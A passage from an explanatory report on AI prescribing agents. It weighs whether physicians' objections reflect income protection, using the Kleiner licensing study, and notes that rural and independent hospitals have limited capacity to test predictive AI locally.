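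Some critics also suspect that doctors oppose AI prescribing partly to protect their income. Kleiner and colleagues (*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, 2016) compared US states with different rules for nurse practitioners. They found that physicians earned more, and nurse practitioners less, where only physicians could prescribe controlled drugs. Stricter rules were associated with prices 3–16% higher for a child's routine check-up, and the researchers found no sign that these rules made care safer, as measured by infant deaths and malpractice premiums.

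The comparison with agents is limited because nurse practitioners have clinical training, examine patients and answer individually for their decisions. It is also hard to tell whether money motivates a particular objection. Members of Utah's medical board want a clinician to reassess patients before each renewal, which would create paid visits but could also find the stomach ulcer. US doctors usually earn nothing for approving a renewal from a queue, and might be glad to lose that work. Companies that sell agents have at least as much money at stake as the doctors who oppose them. Whether an objection about missed ulcers is correct does not depend on who benefits from it, and a trial can test it.

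The case for using agents to widen access to care is strongest in places with few doctors, but these places are also the least able to test an agent. ASTP found that 37% of independent US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in larger systems, and that the independent ones were less likely to evaluate it locally. AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* warns that for rural and independent hospitals this gap can become a gap in care. CHAI offers free guidance designed partly for small community clinics (CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026)), but clinics would still need money for local tests, such as having two physicians review 300 cases every three months. If a state or an insurer wants agents to reach these patients first, it will probably have to pay for those tests.
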